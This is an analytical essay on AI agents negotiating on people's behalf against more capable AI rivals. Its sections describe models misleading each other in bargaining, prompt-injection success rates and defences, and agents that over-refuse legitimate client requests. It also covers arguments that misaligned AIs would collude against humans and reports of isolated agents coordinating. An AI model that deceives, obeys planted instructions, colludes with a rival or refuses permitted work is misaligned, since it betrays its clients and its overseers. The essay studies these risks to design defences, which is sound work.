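| **GPT-5.2 sells** | 37.9% | 35.2% |
| **GPT-5-mini sells** | 52.3% | 41.9% |

The stronger model got more whether it was buying or selling. As a seller, it also held out an average of 0.43 rounds longer against the smaller model and earned $931, while the smaller model earned $680 selling to the stronger one.

The table also shows that when the rival uses GPT-5.2, switching from GPT-5-mini to GPT-5.2 gains a buyer 2.7 percentage points and a seller 14.4. On these figures, narrowing the capability gap between people's representatives and companies' AIs, as Greenblatt wanted, would help some clients far more than others.

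The flagships of the three companies produced a stranger pattern. The table again gives the buyer's share, with the sellers in rows.

| | GPT-5.2 buys | Gemini-3-Pro buys | Qwen3-Max buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.2 sells** | 37.9% | 54.3% | 59.1% |
| **Gemini-3-Pro sells** | 43.0% | 53.9% | 61.2% |
| **Qwen3-Max sells** | 66.4% | 79.0% | 91.4% |

Liang and Xu emphasize that Qwen3-Max was the weakest seller against other companies' models and that Gemini-3-Pro was the strongest buyer, with an average of 66.7%. But Gemini's average includes purchases from Qwen, the easiest seller, while Qwen's average as a buyer from other companies' models does not. Against each seller separately, Qwen was the most successful of the three buyers and GPT-5.2 the least. Results seem to favor the buyer when Qwen is on either side, and to lean toward the seller when GPT-5.2 is.

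A model that does well as a buyer may do badly as a seller, so a client can't choose an advocate by a single measure of bargaining strength. It is also unclear whether a person bargaining for survival would be more like a buyer or a seller. Liang and Xu did not identify why performance differs by role. The cause could be the training data, the companies' reward criteria or their safety training.

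The paper concludes that a provider's bargaining habits can override capability, but its results support a somewhat weaker claim. All three models in the second table were flagships, and the pairings of stronger with weaker models stayed within one company's family. The provider clearly matters among models of roughly similar ability, where changing which company's model acted as the seller shifted the result by 7 to 18 percentage points. A wide capability gap between models from different companies could still outweigh these habits.

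### Bargaining power the agents did not use

Liang and Xu also varied how much each agent lost by delay, which changes which one should get the better deal. Each agent had a discount factor, and both agents knew both factors. A profit one round later was worth 90% as much to an agent with a factor of 0.9, and 40% as much to one with a factor of 0.4. A patient agent loses little by rejecting a poor offer and waiting, so an impatient opponent should give way to avoid the larger loss it would take from delay.

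In theory, fully rational agents would leave the buyer with about 13% of the profit if the seller has a factor of 0.9 and the buyer 0.4, and about 91% if the factors are reversed. When models negotiated with copies of themselves, the buyer got 40.2% in the first case and 70.9% in the second. The agents responded to the difference in power, but the buyer's share changed by only about 31 percentage points rather than the predicted 78.

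The side in the weaker position thus got much better terms than theory predicts. It would still be risky to rely on these results to expect more for humans than the one unit out of a hundred that Nash's solution gave them in the very unequal contest. The models may have absorbed a human preference for even splits, or they may have been unable to calculate how strong their position was. A far more capable AI might share that preference, but it would have no trouble calculating its strength.

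Negotiations between different companies' flagship models provide slight evidence that this leniency will not soon disappear. Buyers got 46.1% when delay hurt them most and 80.6% when it hurt the seller most, so these models also stopped well short of using all their bargaining power. But every model in the study could have exploited its opponent more than it did, and an advocate would be unwise to rely on a rival continuing to miss such opportunities.

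Patience still influenced the split more than any other factor in the main experiment. Liang and Xu found that patience, model tier, the retailer's demand and who made the first offer together explained only about 15% of the variation in the buyer's share, and patience accounted for 90% of that explained variation. The company behind the model accounts for some of the rest, but the outcome of a single negotiation remained hard to predict.

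### Whether instructions can make up for a weaker model

A client who can't get a better model may still be able to give their agent better instructions, but telling agents to bargain aggressively had no clear effect on prices in Anthropic's office market. Some participants wanted their agent to be nice to colleagues, while another told his to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After Anthropic accounted for this, the difference shrank to around $1. Aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more than others. Neither of these last two differences was statistically significant.

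The agents did follow their instructions. Rowan's agent, for example, stayed in character as a cowboy throughout. But sounding tough didn't change the price much. The two groups had also chosen their own instructions, so they may have differed in other ways.

Other researchers have found larger effects from prompting. Anthropic acknowledges some tension with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, in which people's characteristics and how they prompted their agents affected the results. Liang and Xu point out that everyone in this study used the same model. They add that prompt strategy appeared to be a central influence in Vaccaro's competition, in which 286 people wrote prompts for negotiating agents. A carefully designed strategy also differs greatly from a request to be aggressive.

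Liang and Xu's results suggest that the negotiation rules may matter as much as the model. When GPT-5-mini negotiated with a copy of itself using only numerical offers, without written messages, the buyer's share rose from 41.9% to 51.3%. Replacing the buyer with GPT-5.2 in ordinary negotiations, with messages allowed, raised it to 52.3%, only one percentage point more. But the same restriction to numerical offers helped sellers who used Google's middle-tier and flagship models. A client who insisted on numerical offers alone would therefore need to know how both models negotiate without messages.

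Another option is to make the advocate more patient than its client. Liang and Xu point out that AI agents exchange offers in seconds, so an advocate can hold out for many rounds even if its client could not wait for months. In the experiment, each agent received its opponent's patience as an established fact. A real rival would have to rely on the advocate's claim to be patient, and might also know that the client was running out of food or money. The instruction to be patient would then work no better than any other promise or threat the rival has reason to doubt.

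### How far this extends to a far more capable rival

Most of the capability gaps in these experiments were small compared with the one an advocate for humanity would face. Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5 are closely related models, as are GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2. Even GPT-3.5 could follow everything its strongest opponents said about a car. The results suggest that the weaker side loses more when the gap within a model family is wider, but a $2.68 loss on an office sale can't be extrapolated to negotiations with a superintelligence.

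Even an outmatched advocate can lose no more than the surplus if it never goes below its client's limit. To stay within that limit, it has to know which deals are worse than no deal. The flagships in the supply game made no loss-making agreements, but they could calculate the value of any contract from the figures in their prompts, and their opponents were no more capable than they were. A far more capable AI could offer technology whose effects an advocate cannot work out. The advocate might then accept a ruinous deal, believing it was well within its limit.

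The experiments also fixed what would happen without a deal. A seller couldn't take money from the buyer's account or be kept by the buyer from finding another customer. A much stronger AI might be able to change the no-deal outcome during the talks, for instance by quietly replacing the workers whose cooperation the humans were offering to sell.

The finding that people didn't notice when a weaker agent represented them probably carries over better, because it depends more on the client than on the rival. If employees could not tell that a ruby had sold for about half of what it could have fetched, people would have even more trouble judging a settlement over computing power or land in space, because they would have no market price or second run to compare it with.

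A more useful experiment would test the same competent advocate against increasingly capable rivals. Zhu and colleagues took a small step in this direction by testing six sizes of Qwen2.5, but their agents haggled over products with known retail prices. A more revealing test would use goods that only the stronger model could properly value, and measure how often the advocate accepted a deal its client should have refused.

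## How a rival could deceive, persuade or recruit the advocate

Even a perfectly loyal advocate in such a test could recommend a ruinous deal, because much of what it knows about the rival comes from the rival. A rival could also plant instructions in its messages, recruit the advocate to collude with it, or talk directly to the client. Researchers have measured the effects of planted instructions and of attempts to persuade people fairly well. They have tested deception mostly in small bargaining games and consumer decisions, and the case for expecting collusion is based largely on argument rather than experiments.

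### Deceiving an honest advocate

Suppose a rival offers a technology. The client gains 10 units if it works as described and loses 20 if it doesn't, so the advocate should recommend the deal only if it is more than two-thirds sure that the description is true. The advocate starts out 50% sure. It runs a test that every sound technology passes and that, it believes, only one in five unsound ones would pass. The technology passes, which raises the advocate's confidence to 83%, so it recommends the deal.

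But if the rival can make anything pass the test, the advocate learns nothing from the result. The real probability is still 50%, and the client loses 5 units on average. These figures are invented. The advocate calculates correctly but underestimates what the rival can fake, a mistake that becomes more likely as the capability gap widens.

Today's models already mislead each other when they bargain, though they gain little from it. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) had five models bargain with copies of themselves over cheap goods such as rice and soap. In some games, one agent knew both sides' price limits, while the other knew only its own limit and a range for its opponent's. An AI judge rated how honestly the better-informed agent spoke about its own limit, from 0 for outright lies to 4 for complete openness. Every model averaged between 1.0 and 1.3, close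 to the rating for claims that are misleading but technically true. The less-informed agents were slightly too trusting.

The less-informed agents got the better deals, the opposite of what theory predicts. When only the seller knew both limits, the buyer took 58–70% of the surplus, depending on the model. When only the buyer knew them, the seller took 62–68%. Miceli-Barone and colleagues attribute this to informed agents giving way to ambitious offers from opponents who didn't know how ambitious their offers were.

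This weakness may not last, because training for profit made a model a tougher and less honest negotiator. The researchers trained the small model Qwen3-8B to earn as much as possible against an untrained copy of itself. Trained buyers lowered the price by about 45% of the surplus, and trained sellers raised it by 35% or 47%, depending on the training method. With one method, the average price was above the most the buyer should have paid. The honesty rating fell by about 0.35 for buyers and by up to 0.72 for sellers, although the training did not reward deception.

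An advocate can protect itself by relying on evidence the rival did not supply. *Loyal Agents* tests this by giving an agent reliable sources mixed with manipulated material and asking it to make decisions, such as which investment to recommend. Claude Opus 4.8 chose the option that the reliable sources supported in 88% of cases, GPT-5.5 in 84%, and three small open models in 52–59%. Extra training raised the small models to 66–80%. After that, they failed mainly because they reasoned badly about the genuine evidence.

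In that benchmark, the agent always had enough reliable evidence to find the right answer. An advocate bargaining over technology only the rival understands may have no such evidence. It could still choose which samples people test, ask for benefits that are easy to verify, and give no weight to claims it can't check. These precautions would protect the client from some bad deals but would also rule out good ones.

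### Text that the advocate takes for an instruction

Prompt injection works because a language model receives both its client's instructions and its rival's messages as text and doesn't reliably keep them apart. In Liu's benchmark of consumer negotiations, 17 open-weight models followed a planted instruction in 5–57% of the negotiations that contained one. Planted instructions raised the share of negotiations with a breach of duty by 16 percentage points. False deadlines and invented legal rules had no clear effect.

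Better negotiators were not reliably safer. The model with the best overall score complied with the rival's instruction in 25% of cases. A much smaller model from the same family had the lowest rate, 5%, but it represented its client faithfully only a quarter of the time. Among the Qwen3.5 models, the smallest complied in 15% of cases and one about ten times its size in 57%. A model probably needs some skill to carry out any instruction, including a rival's.

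*Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) reports even higher rates for shopping agents that use AP2, a protocol for payments by AI agents. One kind of planted instruction succeeded in 90% of trials against a small model. More capable models resisted such instructions, but false claims about a product still led them to buy the wrong thing.

That is more worrying for an advocate than the 90%. Defenses against injection look for instructions, and a false claim contains none. The agent reasons from the claim to a bad choice. A signed record can show what the client authorized and what the agent bought, but not whether the agent had good reasons. Better defenses against injection may therefore leave advocates just as vulnerable to ordinary lies.

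Defenses do help against injection itself. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) measured how often attacks succeeded with each added layer of protection. The last column below is a calculation that assumes ten independent attempts.

| Protection | Attacks that succeed | Chance that at least one of ten succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.2% | Over 99.9% |
| Content filter | 41.0% | 99.5% |
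| Filter, plus stricter separation of instructions from data | 23.4% | 93% |
| Full set of defenses | 8.7% | 60% |

A rival can make far more than ten attempts in a long negotiation. These attempts would not be independent, because an attack that fails once may always fail, but a rival can also learn from its failures. Most of the attacks that beat the full set of defenses were sophisticated, the kind a more capable rival would send.

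Clients can also make their advocate harder to manipulate by giving it less discretion. *Who Pays the Price?* (2026) tested shopping agents with and without two parts of the user's request that left the agent some discretion. Removing them lowered the success rate of attacks by about 12 and 17 percentage points. An agent told to use its own judgment can do what an attacker wants without exceeding its mandate. The bland mandates that large populations tend to produce would be especially risky because they leave so much to the advocate's judgment.

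Developers could train advocates to be more suspicious, but a suspicious advocate may refuse its own client's legitimate requests. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* tested 13 leading models. Nine failed their client in at most a fifth of the tests. Three failed in more than half, mostly because they refused legitimate requests. Better instructions and training reduced either leaks or refusals but increased the other, and the paper argues that this trade-off is structural.

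*Loyal Agents* gives some reason to doubt that. On the same benchmark, its training cut one small model's refusals from 41.7% to 11.1%, while leaks fell slightly, from 12.0% to 10.2%. This result comes from only one model, and the drop in leaks is about two cases.

### Recruiting the advocate

A rival can recruit an advocate only if the advocate has a goal its client doesn't share. Even when the two sides are very unequal, the rival has something to offer. In the earlier example, the Nash solution gave humans 1 unit out of 100, and they would have accepted anything above 0.5. If the advocate settled for 0.5, the rival would gain half a unit and could give the advocate part of it. The rival could offer much more for the humans' security plans, because those would also improve its chances in a fight.

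*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that AIs with different goals would side with each other, rather than refuse such offers and keep each other in check as some people hope. Superintelligent AIs would reason in increasingly similar ways, so each could predict what the others would do, and they might coordinate without communicating. They might also inspect each other's code and jointly build a successor that pursues a mixture of their goals. People couldn't safely join such a pact because they couldn't verify the successor's goals.

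The essay's main argument doesn't depend on any of this. Powerful parties that hate each other often still cooperate against weaker ones, and the essay attributes this to how easily they communicate. In its example, two industrial nations want a tribe's land, and the tribe offers one of them an alliance against the other. Between its meetings with the tribe, that nation meets its enemy many times. To win small concessions, it hints at the tribe's offer. The enemy learns of the plan and eventually makes a better offer.

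An advocate could end up in a similar position, since it may exchange thousands of messages with the rival for every conversation with its client. Each message gives the two AIs another chance to find terms that suit them both.

A reader of the essay objected that AIs with random selfish goals would be enemies of each other as well as of humans. AIs partly aligned with humans would naturally gather around human interests, and the rest would ally only out of necessity, like the Axis powers in the Second World War. The reader added that colonial powers mostly fought one another for territory. The writer asked how often colonized peoples had gained from playing their colonizers off against each other. The reader answered that some Native American nations did much better than others, probably in part because of which power they sided with, but didn't claim that colonized peoples usually gained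 this way.

The reader seems right that rivals are likely to compete, and the writer seems right that this competition may not help humans much. But the alliance argument is about AIs that care nothing for people. An advocate is supposed to be one of the partly aligned systems in the reader's coalition, so the argument applies to it only to the extent that its alignment has failed.

Limited experimental evidence suggests that one unwilling agent can greatly reduce collusion. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026), competing agents could use a secret tool only if two of them agreed to it, and a single model that refused blocked most of the alliances the others sought. Collusion between the advocate and the rival would require both to agree, so the advocate could prevent it by refusing. Keeping agents apart may be harder than it sounds, since the evaluation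 organization METR reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated AI agents had coordinated with one another.

### Whether a shared base model adds to the risk

Developers often adapt one large *base model* for many purposes, so an advocate and its rival could share one. The main danger is that they also share a fault, so evidence that the rival is misaligned is a reason to suspect the advocate. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one model in ten has a hidden harmful goal and that half of these goals come from the training of the base model. If the rival proves to be misaligned, an advocate built on an unrelated base model still has a 10% chance of being misaligned. An advocate built on the same base model has at least a 50% chance, unless its later training removed the fault.

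A rival that shares the advocate's base model could also run private copies of something very like the advocate and try thousands of messages until it found one that worked. If the advocate's weights are openly available, any rival could do this, even one built on a different base model. This is a drawback of the open models that Kapoor and colleagues want for agent advocates.

Being related doesn't seem to be enough to make models cooperate. Miceli-Barone and colleagues also trained a single model to play both buyer and seller against itself. Prices mostly moved in the seller's favor without settling at an even split of the surplus, and the two sides reached fewer agreements than before training. However, the researchers rewarded each side for its own profit and included no third party to exploit, so the result is weak evidence about whether related models would betray a client.

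An advocate with a different base model therefore seems safer, mainly because it would share fewer faults with the rival and be harder for the rival to rehearse against. But if the rival's developer has by far the best models, a client would have to accept a wider capability gap to get an unrelated advocate.

### Persuading the client directly

A rival that can't influence the advocate may try the client, who gives the advocate its orders. It could persuade the client to accept the terms, widen the advocate's mandate or dismiss the advocate. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, preprint, June 2026) provides strong evidence that current AI systems are persuasive enough to be dangerous in this way.

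In the main experiments, British participants rated a political proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI still moved participants 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Its lead was 4.1 points after the debaters had practiced against it and studied what it would have written in their place.

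The AI's advantage disappeared when the researchers made it write about as briefly and slowly as a person. It normally answered in under a second with almost 300 words, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When its replies were cut to about 55 words and delayed by a minute and a half, it made about 12 claims and did exactly as well as the coached debaters. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and participants were largely unable to tell when their partner was making things up.

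In another experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated conversation, professional canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI raised it by about 21 pence.

Most of these effects faded. Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on giving was undetectable after about four and a half months. This fading won't help a client who has already signed an irreversible agreement. A waiting period before signing might help, but Hackenburg and colleagues didn't measure the effects after a few days or weeks, so we can't tell from their study how long it should be.

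The participants were paid volunteers with little at stake, and they had nobody to check the AI's claims for them. An advocate could do that checking for its client. If the AI persuades mainly by producing claims faster than people can examine them, an advocate that answers just as fast could remove much of its advantage, though the client would then have to decide which of two fluent AIs to believe.

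### Which defenses survive a wide capability gap

Clients could hire several advocates from separate developers and accept only deals that all of them approve. Suppose each of three advocates misses a certain deception 30% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three miss it less than 3% of the time. If a shared blind spot accounts for 20 of those 30 percentage points, all three miss it about 20% of the time. Using separate developers makes shared blind spots less likely, though models trained on much the same text will still have some. Requiring every advocate to approve also blocks more good deals. If each advocate wrongly rejects one good deal in five, again independently, the three together reject almost half of them.

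As the capability gap between the rival and the advocates widens, adding advocates protects less against deception, because a rival that can fool one may be able to fool them all with the same false evidence. Adding advocates should remain more useful against collusion, because the rival has to recruit every advocate and any one of them can expose the attempt.

The advocates could also argue for and against a deal in front of the client. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) supports this for questions with checkable answers. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), an extra round of rebuttal let a weakened AI judge nearly match a stronger judge that had heard no rebuttal. But the judge was easily swayed, and one debater began using capital letters and accusations. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*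 (2026), debate helps people even when it fails to help weaker models, which is a reason to let the client be the judge. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimate that weaker AIs become less able to oversee stronger ones as the gap between them grows, and that debate holds up better than the other methods they tested.

Limited channels are more promising against a far superior rival, because they don't require anyone to recognize a trick. The client could allow only numerical offers on a fixed form, or a few short messages a day, and refuse all direct contact. A numerical form leaves no room for planted instructions and very little for persuasion. Using a fresh copy of the advocate for each session would make it harder for the rival to win the advocate over gradually. A reader of the alliance essay suggested a related measure for AIs that people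 still operate, giving them separate small tasks and no memory of earlier ones so that they have little opportunity to conspire.

These restrictions also stop the advocate from explaining, asking questions and finding out what the rival wants. They fail completely if the rival can reach the client some other way, and a misaligned AI with internet access probably could.

Human approval of the final terms gives less protection than it seems to. The client would be judging a settlement too complicated for the advocate to understand fully, perhaps after hearing from a rival that persuades better than any human expert. The client can do more before the talks begin, when the rival has not yet made an offer. They could decide what the advocate may never give away, how much it may risk in one step, and how long to wait before signing anything irreversible.

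Such limits work whether or not anyone detects a deception, as long as the clients keep to them. A very capable rival would presumably argue for an exception, and its argument might even be correct. Clients who can't tell a correct argument from a manipulative one would do better to refuse, even though refusing will sometimes leave them much worse off.

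## Who would build and pay for advocates, and whether they would be enough

Clients can set limits for an advocate only after somebody has built one worth trusting, and that problem is circular if the rival is a misaligned AI. The advocate has to be able to follow what a more capable AI is doing and loyal enough for people to rely on. A developer who knew how to build such a system could presumably have made the rival loyal in the same way, and clients would then not need an advocate. Without that knowledge, the developer would have no good reason to trust the advocate.

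### When an advocate would still be worth building

The objection assumes that the advocate has to be about as capable as the rival. Developers may be able to align a weaker AI and fail with a stronger one. Let *a* be the highest capability at which they can reliably align an AI, *r* the rival's capability, and *u* the lowest capability at which an advocate is of any use against that rival. An advocate is then worth building if

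*u* ≤ *a* < *r*

If *a* is at least as high as *r*, developers can align the rival itself. If *a* is below *u*, any advocate they can trust is too weak to help.

How far *u* lies below *r* depends on the advocate's job. An advocate may need only ordinary competence to pass on facts about its clients, or to trade computing time for medicines that people test one at a time. To judge a technology that only the rival understands, it might need to be nearly as capable as the rival. This answer to the objection is therefore much stronger for an advocate with a few simple tasks than for a general negotiator. Nobody has measured *a* or *u*, and *u* probably rises as rivals get better at deceiving.

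Even a useful advocate competes with alignment research for money and people. As an invented example, suppose the rival has a 20% chance of being misaligned. If it is misaligned, the advocate has a 60% chance of being loyal, and a loyal advocate has a 5% chance of turning a disaster into an acceptable settlement. The advocate then has a 0.6% chance of preventing a disaster. Research that cut the chance of misalignment from 20% to 19% would do more good. With figures like these, a developer that controls both systems should spend most of its effort on aligning the rival.

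People who don't control the more capable AI can't choose to align it. Its developer may be in too much of a hurry to use existing alignment methods, and outsiders who know those methods can't apply them to the AI themselves. A developer that skips safety work may also be ahead, so the people who most need an advocate could face the widest capability gap.

The objection mostly fails when the more capable AI serves an institutional rival. Amazon's shopping agent could be perfectly aligned with Amazon and still work against a shopper, and aligning it more closely with Amazon would only make it more effective at this.

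People might also need the advocate only for a short time, for example while they make a deal with an early scheming AI for honest research help and learn to align its successors. If an advocate had a 1% chance each month of turning against its clients, the risk would be about 6% over six months and 70% over ten years. But a fault present from the start might stay hidden until the advocate had something valuable to give away. A short appointment also does little to protect clients if the advocate signs a permanent agreement on their behalf during that time.

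### The case for giving everyone a representative

Greenblatt claimed in *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)* that aligned and competitive representatives would mostly keep ordinary people from losing influence to institutional rivals.

The best argument for this view is that people don't lose what they already have on the day an AI replaces them at work. Many still have a vote, a home or pension savings, and the right to go to court if somebody takes their property. They would lose these only by missing many smaller changes, which a good representative would warn them about.

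People would also have time to respond to a gradual loss of influence. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that they could study the loss as it happened and use powerful AI to help counter it, whereas it may be too late to stop an AI takeover or a coup once the threat is apparent. If everyone stood to lose, they would also have a very strong incentive to prevent it.

If a representative invests its client's money as well as other investors do, the client's share of the world's wealth stays the same however fast the economy grows. But if other investors earn 10% a year and the client earns 8%, the client's share falls to 58% of its original size over 30 years.

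Equal skill may not be enough either, because people without wages must live on their savings. A client who spends 3% of their savings each year would keep only about 40% of their original share of total wealth after 30 years if everyone else reinvested everything. That client could still be far richer than today if the economy had grown many times over. Representatives could therefore keep people comfortable without preserving their influence. They would have nothing to invest for people without savings.

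### Representatives of unequal strength

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, developed the concept of gradual disempowerment, in which AI replaces human labor and thinking and so weakens people's influence over the economy, culture and the state. In *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement*, Kulveit (2025) thinks representatives would help somewhat but would not solve the problem. He supposes that individuals now have 60% of the influence in the world and that companies and states have 20% each. Individuals would gain influence if only they received AIs, but he finds it strange to expect AIs aligned with individuals and none aligned with the AI companies or the US government. If everyone gets an aligned AI, those who spend more on computing will have more capable ones.

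Kulveit expects individuals to be at a greater disadvantage against large companies than they are now, when the companies already hire better lawyers than the people who sue them. Both sides now think with human brains, and a company is sometimes no cleverer than the best person it has working on the problem, so an individual can outsmart it. He expects a cheap model to lose to a far better one with as much computing power as it can use. Companies would also gain more than individuals from the switch to AIs, because they now lose information and time when work passes between employees, and AIs could share what they know much more easily.

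In a comment on Greenblatt's essay, Kulveit imagined being represented by GPT-4 while the government ran tens of thousands of copies of a much stronger model. He expected the government to convince his representative of whatever it wanted.

He acknowledges that nobody has a good theory of how such differences affect the outcome. His research group, ACS, tried to study this by having AIs bargain with each other, but cut the work to almost nothing for lack of money. Other researchers' negotiation experiments are a little more encouraging than his example, since weaker agents usually lost only part of the surplus. However, a government deals with the same person many times and can change the rules in between.

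Greenblatt claims only that competitive representatives would mostly solve the problem. An example with a badly outmatched representative doesn't refute that, but it does suggest that competitive ones will be hard to provide. One reader of Kulveit's post thought that even equally capable advisers would favor the rich, because some profitable strategies need a lot of capital up front.

### Loyal representatives and collective action

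Kulveit's other argument would apply even if individuals' AIs were as capable as a company's. The company's AIs all work toward the same goals, while a million individuals' AIs each serve a different person.

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and a co-author of the disempowerment paper, has similar doubts. He told 80,000 Hours that AIs aligned with people are the biggest reason for hope, but that people can all see a disaster coming and still fail to prevent it, as may have happened before the First World War. He also gives the example of clickbait, which viewers regret watching and creators know is poor, but creators who make something better get fewer views. Giving each creator a loyal AI wouldn't change this, since honest advice about how to get views would presumably still be to make clickbait.

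Loyalty can even be part of the problem. Suppose that 1,000 people can each pay $100 toward defending a law that protects them all. Each payment brings $1,000 in benefits, spread evenly, so everyone gets $1 from it. If everyone pays, each person ends up $900 better off. But a representative that serves only its own client should advise against paying, because the client would spend $100 to get $1 back.

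AI representatives could make it much easier to escape this trap. They could negotiate an agreement that takes effect only if at least 900 people sign, which would be tedious for people to arrange themselves. If exactly 900 signed, each signer would gain $800, but the 100 who stayed out would each gain $900, so every representative would have a reason to hold back and hope that others signed. Requiring all 1,000 signatures would prevent this but would let any one person block the agreement.

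Another reader of Kulveit's post argued that individual representatives could coordinate much better than human negotiators, so companies would not have all the advantage. The reader assumed that the representatives shared values, which may be true for people defending the same pension law but is much less likely for a whole population deciding how to share out an AI economy.

Kulveit concludes that people also need a state aligned with empowering its citizens. One commenter suggested a version in which the government assigns every citizen an equally powerful AI, and these AIs debate under fixed rules in an enormous parliament. This would address unequal strength between citizens' AIs, but only if citizens could trust the government to run it. Duvenaud argues that Western states have treated people well for the last two or three centuries because they needed them, and AI may remove that need.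 Citizens would probably need good representatives to keep such a state aligned with them, so Kulveit's remedy works better as an addition to Greenblatt's than as a replacement for it.

### People with nothing to trade

Another critic, commenting on Greenblatt's essay, asked what a representative could do for a manual worker completely outclassed by robots. The critic argued that such a person has no resources to bargain with, and that a loyal AI can't change that. Bargaining theory partly supports this, since there may be almost no surplus for even a skilled negotiator to divide.

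But a person without a job may still have a vote, some legal rights and the ability to organize with others, which are useful as long as institutions respect them. The critic's point is strongest once institutions stop respecting them. According to the comment, representatives might then have nothing left to suggest except marching on data centers and military bases.

The critic also thinks representatives would come too late. While the skill of the person using an AI still matters, the lawyers and officials who work for companies and governments will get far more out of it than most people. By the time AI is so good that the user's skill no longer matters, most people will already have lost their power. This argument seems overstated. A representative could explain a pension reform or spot an unfair contract well before it could match a company's legal department, and that help would slow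 the loss of power. Another commenter added that the powerful compete with one another, and that some of them would have reasons to defend a system that others wanted to corrupt.

Greenblatt's proposal therefore seems most useful early. He wants people to negotiate while they still have power, perhaps on their representatives' advice. They could try to turn votes and wages into things that keep their value when wages disappear, such as shares or rights that are hard to repeal. Greenblatt approves of redistributing wealth but thinks campaigning for it is probably a less effective use of effort for now. He also worries that AI may advance too quickly for greater public awareness to help much.

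### Who would pay

If an advocate cost $20 a month, a hypothetical price, advocates for eight billion people would cost about $1.9 trillion a year. People who have lost their wages could not pay for an advocate, and a company that supplied them for free would want to make money from them some other way.

Governments could pay, but the critic of Greenblatt's essay doubts that the AIs would stay loyal to their users. A government might require them to put its laws before their users' wishes, which sounds reasonable, and then rewrite the laws to give itself complete control. Duvenaud expects similar pressure: nearly everyone agrees that an AI shouldn't help people build bombs, but a government may also want to stop it from organizing a very effective protest. Officials could then have AIs that do whatever they ask, while everyone else gets what he calls "hobbled civilian versions".

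Companies can also spread the cost of preparing for negotiations across many customers. A company that spends $1 million studying how to deal with 100,000 customers pays $10 per customer, while a customer who wanted equally thorough preparation would have to pay the full $1 million. Customers could share that cost by using the same provider, which would need to study the company only once. This would make good representation much cheaper, but a fault or secret loyalty in the provider's model would affect all its clients at once.

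### Access to the best models

Greenblatt proposes addressing the problem of control by giving outside firms the right to retrain the companies' models, which he calls *mandatory interoperability*. The firms could change all of a model's weights, the numbers set during training, as well as write instructions for it. Inspectors would check that the company hadn't tampered with this access. Greenblatt compares his proposal to rules that separate a telephone or power network from the businesses that sell services over it, and to Chromium, the software underneath many web browsers.

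He prefers this to making companies publish their models, which he thinks would be hard to enforce and very dangerous once the models were powerful enough. He also doubts that models people run locally could compete with those of large companies. Here he disagrees with Kapoor and colleagues, whose agent advocates depend on open models.

A commenter objected that AI companies get their power from their profits and from having better AI than the public, and that the right to retrain their models would change neither. Others replied that the firms doing the retraining could take some of those profits, and that the public could safely use models too dangerous to publish. Both replies seem right, but only for models that a company already offers to outsiders.

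The comparison with a telephone network is also imperfect because a network can carry any call, while an AI company has to refuse help with bioweapons. Somebody must then decide what else it refuses. Greenblatt would limit the tightest restrictions to dangers of that kind. Companies would have to sell access without terms of service that give them substantial control, or at least be open about how they ban users. This matters because a company that can ban a representative for vaguely defined misuse can also silence it in a dispute with the company.

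Interoperability doesn't give the public access to models that a company keeps for itself, so Greenblatt also wants more frequent releases. A delay matters more when AI is improving faster. Suppose the length of task that the best AI can complete doubles every six months, and the public gets each model three months late. The best public models can then complete tasks about 71% as long as the best private models can. If the length doubled every month instead, the same delay would reduce that to one eighth. A rule that set a maximum delay would therefore protect people less as progress sped up. A strict limit on the capability gap would protect them better, but it could force companies to release models before testing them properly.

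### Whether platforms may shut agents out

A loyal and affordable advocate is of little use if the other side refuses to deal with it. The most important legal test of such a refusal so far is Amazon's case against Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes a shopping assistant. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the assistant can log into a user's Amazon account, look at products and start a purchase. Amazon sued in November 2025, alleging that Perplexity had entered its systems without authorization and disguised the assistant as a human user.

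Perplexity answered that Amazon wanted to suppress a competing product that undermines its advertising. Digiday's *Amazon’s auction trial puts agentic advertising’s trust problem in focus* puts Amazon's advertising revenue at nearly $20 billion a quarter, and an agent has no reason to look at the ads.

In March 2026 a federal judge in California temporarily barred the assistant from Amazon's store, finding strong evidence that Perplexity had violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court in San Francisco, lifted the ban on August 4. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, explains that the judges regarded the assistant as a tool that users employed to access Amazon through their own computers, so Perplexity itself was not accessing the store. The judges also worried that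 Amazon's interpretation of the act could expose ordinary users of AI agents to criminal liability.

In their narrow decision, the judges left open whether Perplexity might be liable on other grounds, and noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and commented on McCarthy's article, asks whether Amazon could now sue the users instead. He also thinks a company that does more to help its users' agents might cross an undefined line and become responsible for what they do.

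Amazon asked the full appeals court to reconsider, but on September 10 the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Ten days later Amazon began blocking Meta's agent Muse, after Meta had refused a request to remove Amazon from it. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) describes a notice telling shoppers that an unauthorized agent violated the conditions of use they had agreed to.

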